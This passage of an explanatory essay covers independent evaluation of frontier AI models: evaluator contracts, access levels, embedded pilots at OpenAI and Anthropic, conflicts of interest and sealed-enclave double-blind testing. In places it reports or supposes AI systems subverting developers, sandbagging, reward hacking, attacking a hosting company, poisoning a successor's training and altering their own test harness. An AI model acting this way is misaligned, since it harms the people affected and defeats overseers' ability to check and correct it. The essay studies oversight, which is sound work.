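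The hardest problem is the lack of a judge both sides accept. An evaluator's contract may let it escalate a dispute within the company, but the company still decides. For factual disputes, the two sides can agree on a test in advance and write down which results would change each side's mind. Anthropic and AISI could do this for the newer models by agreeing on a set of realistic scenarios, and the attack rate that would count against the training explanation, before either runs them. Experiments can't settle how much risk is acceptable, so someone whose authority doesn't come from the developer needs to decide that.

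## Access, payment and the right to publish

Evaluators get nearly all their powers from contracts with the developers they assess. Those contracts determine what evaluators can find out and how much of it the public will hear.

Suppose the developer of the break-in test invites an evaluator to check its result of six successes out of 40. If the contract covers only the scoring, the evaluator can find the two successes that came from shortcuts, but it is not authorised to question whether a test on undefended networks measures the danger. It needs the transcripts to find those shortcuts. The developer may also insist on approving the people who do the work, which is reasonable as a security check but would let it turn away a specialist who criticised its last report.

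An evaluator's findings cannot be trusted if its fee depends on them. A flat fee is much better, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften its criticism.

Evaluators also learn a lot from conversation. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the team dropped two bad runs. Under some contracts, the evaluator cannot publish this unless the company confirms it in a formal statement called an attestation.

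Developers usually see the report before the public does, so they can correct mistakes and repair a weakness before criminals read about it. Under OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors, companies would get time to fix the problems found before publication and could request redactions, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a weakness in a model's safeguards, but less so for an overconfident safety claim, which the company could quietly rewrite.

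A redaction can remove the evidence, the conclusion or both. If an evaluator has to cut the transcripts but may still write "two of the six successes were invalid", readers know its conclusion but have to take it on trust. If the contract is also secret, they can't tell that anything is missing.

Someone also has to settle disagreements about access and redactions. If the contract names only a manager at the company, the evaluator's last resort is to complain publicly or withdraw. A board committee with no role in launching products is a better judge, although it is still part of the company.

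### Levels of access

Evaluators describe access to a model on a scale borrowed from software testing:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as a customer would.
- With grey-box access, it also gets some of what customers don't see, such as the model's raw reasoning or a version without safeguards.
- With white-box access, it can examine the numbers that make up the model and the activity inside it, and sometimes retrain it.

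Deeper access mainly helps an evaluator find things that a model's answers don't reveal. In the Anthropic experiment with a planted hidden objective, the one team that failed could only query the model. OpenAI gave outside testers grey-box access to GPT-5 in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers worked with early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), and those studying biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations read the model's reasoning directly, which let them look for deliberate underperformance that might not show in the answers.

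The scale covers access to the model but not to the company around it. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. An evaluator with a complete copy of the model could still know nothing about those procedures. The timing of access also matters, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by poisoning the training of its successor. Apollo Research's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final checkpoint, so tests of that checkpoint could not have caught it.

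Employee-level access lets evaluators use roughly the same systems, documents and conversations as the developer's own risk staff. This gives them an opportunity to gather evidence, but a company's announcement that it has embedded evaluators is not evidence about its models, and the evaluators have nothing to report until they complete tests. Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

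### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for evaluators, has tried to set minimum requirements for independent evaluations. Its standard, AEF-1, includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Evaluators state on the checklist whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

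Readers can learn from a published checklist what conditions an evaluator worked under, but those conditions may still have been poor. METR was an early adopter of AEF-1 and used it for its report on four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that, for this exercise, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. An evaluator can therefore follow the standard even when the developer decides which confidential facts become public.

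The Forum asked for considerably more in an open letter of September 18, 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
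2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
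4. Companies should not be able to retaliate over unflattering findings. This calls for protection from lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on afterwards.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Companies could withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

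More than 100 people signed, all in a personal capacity. Some work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would benefit from the access the signatories demand. Many others are academics, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The third and fifth conditions are hard to meet together. An evaluator with the same access as an employee will learn more confidential information, so the company will want to redact more of the evaluator's report. This happened in METR's November review of Anthropic, when METR had its best access so far but readers saw the smallest share of the evidence. The letter limits the permissible reasons for a redaction. But one of them, "critical interests in intellectual property", could cover almost any detail about how a company trains its models, so much would depend on who interprets the phrase.

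### From the 2025 contracts to the 2026 pilots

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which show how little testers could once promise to tell the public. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Confidential information included all output from unreleased models, including unreleased versions and snapshots. A tester who found a serious problem in an early checkpoint could therefore need permission to describe it even after a later version went on sale. The contract terms were also confidential.

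OpenAI said it reviewed assessors' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. It offered to pay every assessor, in cash or free use of its models, and never made payment depend on the results. Some assessors declined the money. These terms were adequate for an assessor that trusted OpenAI to be reasonable, but they gave little protection if OpenAI acted unreasonably.

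Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators much more access. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with the four pilots that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

| Evaluator and developer | Question | Access | A term or practice that shapes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Staff interviews, internal training data and scores of unreleased models; since October, a METR team has had much the same access as employees | METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
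| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Apollo needs an attestation or independent proof before it can publish what employees tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
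| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site with a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The internals of models, which it analyses with its own platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

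(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.)

METR's pilot gives the evaluator the most control over what it investigates, since METR can follow up anything suspicious within the run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its internal monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a wider question, which OpenAI has divided into four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent subversion, so its researchers will know where problems are likely to be, but they may also have to judge methods they helped to study.

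Goodfire's work is hard to classify as independent assessment. The company will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed it. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that the firm values its independence, but an assessor that a developer recently wanted to buy is in an awkward position if it has to report unfavorable findings.

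Apollo's redaction rules are better than the 2025 rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. It plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and one on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

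The attestation rule could distort those reports if Apollo had no right to mention refusals. Suppose employees tell Apollo five reassuring things and five worrying ones, and Apollo cannot establish any of them independently. If OpenAI attests to all the reassuring statements but only two of the worrying ones, readers see only those seven. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI declines an attestation and how this limits its conclusions, so readers could learn that three statements are missing, but not what they were. The employees might have been mistaken, so a developer has a fair reason to check hearsay before publication, but it should have to answer within a fixed time.

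### Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the fullest account of its terms. Its pilot is also the closest of the four to review in the strict sense, because it examines whether OpenAI's own tests would catch a model that deceives or manipulates people, or cheats to earn a reward.

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI begins in early December 2026. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use at least one internal-only model and read the models' raw reasoning. They can review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also run some of their own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined,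 and how this affected its conclusions.

Letting OpenAI select the tests that Transluce reviews could make the full set look better than it is. Suppose OpenAI has 30 alignment tests, six of them badly flawed, and shows Transluce ten. A random choice would include two flawed tests on average. If OpenAI chose its ten best, Transluce would probably see none of the flawed ones and might conclude that the whole set was sound. Transluce can guard against this by asking for a list of all the tests and picking some itself. If OpenAI refused, Transluce would publish the refusal.

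Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Under the appeals process, Transluce takes a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over the company, will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

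The public will see less than Transluce does. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI gets the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That phrase covers far more than the critical interests in the open letter, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

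The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Suppose one of OpenAI's tests catches deception nine times out of ten in a released model but only three times out of ten in a stronger internal one. Transluce could give both figures to the committee but only the first to the public, so readers would overestimate the test. OpenAI's own staff are also using the stronger model. Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This restriction leaves them the same control over findings about their most advanced systems.

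By the open letter's standards, the pilot does well on payment, contact with the board and openness about its own terms. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1. The pilot does less well on redaction, and Transluce lists no protection from retaliation among its terms. Transluce says the arrangement "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while negotiating with OpenAI for better access. Nothing suggests that it will soften its findings, but a contract that set the terms of both assessments at the start would have removed the temptation to do so.

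### The dispute over "employee-like" access

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge, and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field. Many safety researchers thought the November pilots fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

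Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considered these conversations important because "they tell you what you're missing". Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

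An evaluator who can read only formal documents will mostly find problems that someone has already written up. An engineer might ask on Slack, for example, why a monitor has been silent for two days. Slack also contains a lot of private and commercial material, so OpenAI has a legitimate reason for caution, but it could let assessors search relevant teams' channels without opening the rest.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also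 includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, which he found plausible. He also noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He saw this as an apparent retreat, though he hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

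After the promise and before the pilots, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three maintained that they had acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time. They also worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

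The argument sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI now took Apollo's whole remit to be just "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He was also disappointed by what he considered an attempt to influence decisions during talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men and a memo in which Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. Apollo had said earlier that even the announced terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

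OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Employees can talk to their colleagues without prior approval, and Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is not like an employee's. It is less clear whether OpenAI also narrowed the pilot after announcing it. The announcement offered Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for its first stage. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that. However, Chen spoke of "initial" access, so OpenAI may mean to add the rest later.

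The scope matters because Apollo has four claims to check. Suppose OpenAI's argument needs all four to be true, and an outsider starts out 80 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the outsider should be 41 percent confident that all four are true. Excellent work on the training claim might raise confidence in that claim to 99 percent, but confidence in all four together would rise only to 51 percent. Equally good work on every claim would raise it to 96 percent. But the claims are connected, because a model whose training did not reward subversion is less likely to attempt it in use. Evidence that training did not reward subversion should therefore raise overall confidence somewhat more than this calculation does, though it still could not show that OpenAI's monitors would notice an attempt.

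The dispute also tests Apollo's right to speak publicly. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Meinke's complaint was about those conditions and limits. OpenAI can dispute his facts, but if companies treat such complaints as pressure tactics, evaluators may hesitate to make them while they still need something from the company. The dispute matters beyond this pilot because OpenAI has argued that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models and that the industry can host outside assessors instead. The strength of that argument depends on how much access companies give those assessors.

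### Gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman disputes that the evaluators themselves are independent. In the first part of his critique, he described ties between the Forum's members and the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. He replied on December 3, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), that the standard is full of loopholes.

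Bak-Coleman illustrates these conflicts of interest with an invented evaluator who once co-founded an AI company with his sister. The evaluator gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While the evaluator is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he fears that a critical report would lose him both the job and any future evaluations. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

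Bak-Coleman's strongest point is that AEF-1's question about staff covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract, or is negotiating for a job. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent years too, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one member of METR's team for the November review of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, though the checklist correctly recorded that nobody worked for both at once. He also found that a former OpenAI employee had contributed to METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, and that the checklist for that report did not mention the earlier job.

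None of this shows that the findings were biased. A former employee may know a company's problems especially well, and METR's review of Anthropic was not flattering. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures page for the job talks, so readers could find out about them. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which a careful evaluator would take to include a job offer. But a checklist is meant to catch what people forget or would rather not mention, so the Forum could add a question about the past four years and another about current job negotiations. Anyone negotiating for a job should also take no part in the final judgement.

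An evaluator may also have ties to a rival of the developer it reviews. AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under review but does not expressly forbid control by a rival, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. The open letter is stricter and would bar ownership or governance by any leading AI company. Goodfire may be an example of an evaluator with ties to a rival, because Anthropic invested in it in April 2025 and it is now an assessor at OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or whether it still holds the stake. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant. Panel members with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

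Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with a large holding in Anthropic would gain from a favourable report on the company or a bad one on OpenAI. Readers ought to know that, so disclosure would help. Bak-Coleman's other objection is that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Disclosure does little about this, because readers already know that evaluators want further access.

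The Forum had acknowledged in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective, and that conditions like AEF-1's needed to be codified and enforced. Bak-Coleman's criticisms are a useful starting point for that work. They weaken the case for treating a completed checklist as proof of independence, but publishing one still gives readers more information than publishing nothing.

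### Who should pay, and who should choose

An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as Transluce has for its pilot, often has to rely on philanthropy, and critics then object to the donors. Some have already faulted evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. Such attacks are easy to make, because a politician or company that dislikes a finding can point to the funder without addressing the evidence. Having many different funders would make these attacks less effective, as would publishing enough data for a hostile reader to repeat the analysis.

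The open letter calls for funding that evaluators can rely on after an unflattering report, but does not specify a mechanism. One possibility is a common fund. Each developer would pay in according to its revenue or its spending on computing, and a body that no developer controlled would pay the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could not reduce the evaluator's income without breaking its commitment to the fund. Multi-year grants paid in advance would offer some of the same protection and be easier to start.

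Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays. Suppose half of all competent evaluators would judge a certain safety claim unproven. A developer that knows the leanings of four of them, and can choose whom to invite, has a 94 percent chance of finding at least one who would accept the claim (1 − 0.5^4). The public would then nearly always read a favourable review, even if every evaluator were honest and no matter who paid the fee. If the fund's managers assigned the evaluator at random, the chance of a favourable review would be 50 percent, matching the split of opinion in the field.

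Assigning reviewers has drawbacks. A good reviewer of biological tests may lack the skills to examine software that monitors agents, so the managers would have to choose from the few qualified groups. Developers would also want to exclude people who pose a security risk. They could keep a limited right to object if they gave reasons and someone else ruled on the objection.

Even with independent funding, evaluators would depend on developers for access to the models. An evaluator with ten years of guaranteed income still can't examine a training run if the company refuses. A contract can reduce this dependence by committing the developer to several rounds of access before the first one begins, with a minimum that it cannot withdraw because of what the evaluator finds.

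## Testing when the model and the test must both stay secret

A contract can oblige a developer not to record an evaluator's test questions, but the evaluator usually can't check whether the developer complies. Most outside tests run through the developer's own servers, so the questions could end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test. The evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but developers almost never hand over a model's weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received an advanced model's weights in order to protect a test.

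Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem. The model's owner and the evaluator each have a private set of information, which they want to hide from the other, and a required set, which they need from the other for the evaluation. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something the other wants to hide, and it is mutual when this is true in both directions. Information here includes access to models and data, as well as assurances, for example that the tested version is the one on sale.

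The developer may want to hide the model's weights, design, training methods, training data, and the details of its safeguards. An evaluator can have good reasons to ask for any of these. For instance, without the training data, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model worked out an answer or had seen something similar in training.

The evaluator wants to hide its questions and sometimes its methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Volkswagen might not have managed this if it had known less about the test procedure. A developer doesn't need to read the questions, but it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but that would expose the questions.

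Bucknall and colleagues judged the existing arrangements inadequate, especially for evaluators. Some developers offered certain customers "zero data retention", but it was unclear whether evaluators got this or could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Evaluators also had little bargaining power, because a developer that disliked their terms could refuse to take part. A badly written law could reverse the imbalance and put models' security at risk. Like current practice, most proposals for deeper access protected the developer's secrets but let the developer see the whole audit.

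### One small test in sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

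Users also need to know what software the enclave is running. The chip identifies software by its hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads and sends out a signed list of the hashes, a step called attestation. If the source code is public and everyone who builds it gets an identical file, outsiders can work out what the hashes should be.

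Suppose a developer claims that its model gives harmful help in response to at most 5 percent of requests about cyberattacks. An evaluator has written 100 secret requests to check this. The test could run as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model. The evaluator publishes one of its requests and scoring program. It first adds a long random number to the file, because otherwise someone could guess the requests and compare fingerprints.
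2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but cannot look inside.
3. Each side sends the enclave a new random number and receives a signed report tied to that number, which shows that the report is fresh. Each side then compares the software's fingerprints with the ones it expects.
4. Both sides upload their code, with trade secrets blacked out, and their real material over encrypted connections. They may exchange dummy versions beforehand to get their programs working together.
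5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
6. The software in the enclave checks the model and the requests against the published fingerprints, runs the test and counts three harmful answers. It releases a signed statement with the two fingerprints and the result, "3 out of 100".
7. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the temporary key.

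Approving the code is the hardest part, because a blacked-out passage could copy the requests and send them to the developer. Trask and colleagues point out that secret code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, that are not themselves secret. A program can therefore check that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This assures the evaluator that the hidden code cannot leak its requests, without revealing what the code does.

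Trask and colleagues' protocol fingerprints only the enclave's software. Fingerprinting the model and the test as well, as in this example, would take little extra work and would allow later checks. If the developer accused the evaluator of swapping in harder requests, an arbitrator could recompute the test's fingerprint from the evaluator's file and compare it with the original. A regulator could do the same with the model the developer sells.

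The two sides also have to limit what leaves the enclave. An evaluator could calculate more precise statistics if it received the probability the model gave to each possible next word. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that these probabilities can reveal parts of the model's design.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this approach to protect both a company's proprietary model and an outsider's secret test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) names four partners. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed uploads and approvals. MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, supplied prompts for a test run by AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that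 would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that had been generally available since July 2025. AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud, inside Confidential Space, which Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* describes as an enclave that protects code and data even from the cloud provider.

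OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers. AVERI decrypted the answers and graded them on its own. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

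| | Google | AVERI | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | In part | No |
| Test prompts and answers | No | Yes | No |
| Findings | Confidential report | Yes | No |

The pilot is evidence that the method can work, but nobody published a score, so the public learned nothing from it about Gemini's safety. AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind.

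The pilot was a clear advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the British institute tested the same idea with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The computation took just over a minute, but neither side had a real secret to protect. Bucknall and colleagues also noted that the evaluator in that trial could see the model's architecture.

Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computing overhead at less than 5 percent, based on NVIDIA's measurements of the chip. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The team hopes that standard tools will eventually make the checks as routine as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

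They also acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design in three ways. Google's software for running the model contained proprietary parts that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all the code and the approved list could not cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

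These gaps are more serious because Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them, so AVERI was relying partly on Google to keep its prompts secret from Google. Google could not see the prompts without subverting its own software or services, and there is no sign that it did. That is a weaker guarantee than Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

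The partners could have reduced this dependence by renting the enclave from another company, such as Microsoft, whose cloud the 2024 trial used. A developer might worry about loading its weights onto a competitor's machines, but the competitor could read them only with the chip manufacturer's help or by exploiting a flaw in the system.

Larger models will also be harder to test this way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The type of H100 used in the pilot holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone would take 13 chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them.

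Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be most useful for highly sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or those run by governments. A test like the 40 simulated break-ins would be much harder to seal inside an enclave than a list of questions, because its networks and harness would have to run there too. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tried to alter its own harness, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But their protocol takes fingerprints only when software loads, so it would have to keep taking them during the test to detect such a change.

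### Intermediaries, mathematical proofs and secure rooms

Instead of using an enclave, the two sides could give their secrets to a neutral organisation. Bucknall and colleagues list this as a possible solution. It needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the organisation would have to be trustworthy.

NIST (2026) launched a testing programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, on July 27 and scheduled the first tests for August. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same measures. Developers learn how their models compare with others without seeing the questions, and data providers find out how well leading models do the task without running a test themselves.

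The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency will publish the results but protect the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that is not classified. NIST accepts very few outside models and tests in the first of the programme's four phases. It also warns that scores on so few datasets may not carry over to new ones. None of the initial tasks measures a dangerous ability, so the programme is useful here mainly as an example of how a government could keep both the model and the test secret.

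A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no intermediary. In the small test, the developer would publish a fingerprint of its model and then attach a proof to each answer, showing that the model with that fingerprint had produced it. The evaluator could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

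The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined also assume that the developer can see the whole audit, so they protect the model but not the test. Ideally, the evaluator would have proof that the developer had not recorded the test questions, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that provided it.

Evaluators can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using machines that prevent them from copying the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. Since then, METR has worked inside Anthropic, and Transluce has arranged six weeks on site at OpenAI. On-site work is better suited to open-ended investigations than to secret tests, because the evaluator would have to run the tests on the developer's machines.

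| Method | Who could see both secrets | What the two sides have to trust | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Nobody, if it works as designed | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company and the approved code | Fixed sets of secret questions |
| Neutral intermediary | The intermediary | Its honesty and security | Comparing many models on the same data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer, in the proposals so far | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Showing which model gave an answer |
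| Secure room | The developer, if the test runs on its machines | The developer's promise not to record the test | Open-ended investigation |

An evaluator could combine two of these methods by running its secret questions in an enclave and investigating everything else on site.

### What a sealed test leaves unproved

In the small test, the signed statement shows that the evaluator's scoring program counted three harmful answers from a particular model to a particular set of 100 requests. The model's true rate of harmful answers could still be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), so the test doesn't prove the developer's claim of at most 5 percent. The requests might also be so crude that almost any model would refuse them. An enclave would sign the result "six out of 40" for a break-in test even if four servers never started.

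Secrecy makes such faults harder to find, because the developer cannot point them out. METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's early models. Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more information about the model. Evaluators might still waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would keep more of their independence.

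A sealed test also does not show that the tested model is the one in use. The developer supplies the model and knows when it will be tested, so it could supply an unusually cautious version. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. A published fingerprint would work as this identifier, but only if someone also fingerprints the model that customers use.

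A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. The product also includes hidden instructions, filters and settings, any of which can change its behaviour. A developer may also compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer would therefore have to declare every version it uses, and attestation would have to cover the software on the machines that serve customers.

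Finally, everyone has to trust the hardware. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, an attacker could forge the reports the method depends on. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so users have to trust what Intel or AMD says they do. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited because those layers are identical for every customer, which makes them a poor way to target one evaluator.

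The security firm CENSUS tested enclaves on A3 cloud machines, the type Google used in its pilot. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* reports that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. It also reports that the source code for some of the fingerprinted firmware was unavailable, that certain stored keys could not be revoked, and that users had to trust services run by the vendors. An evaluator could reasonably accept these risks for harmful-content prompts but refuse them for questions containing classified details about weapons.

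### Secret tests and public scrutiny

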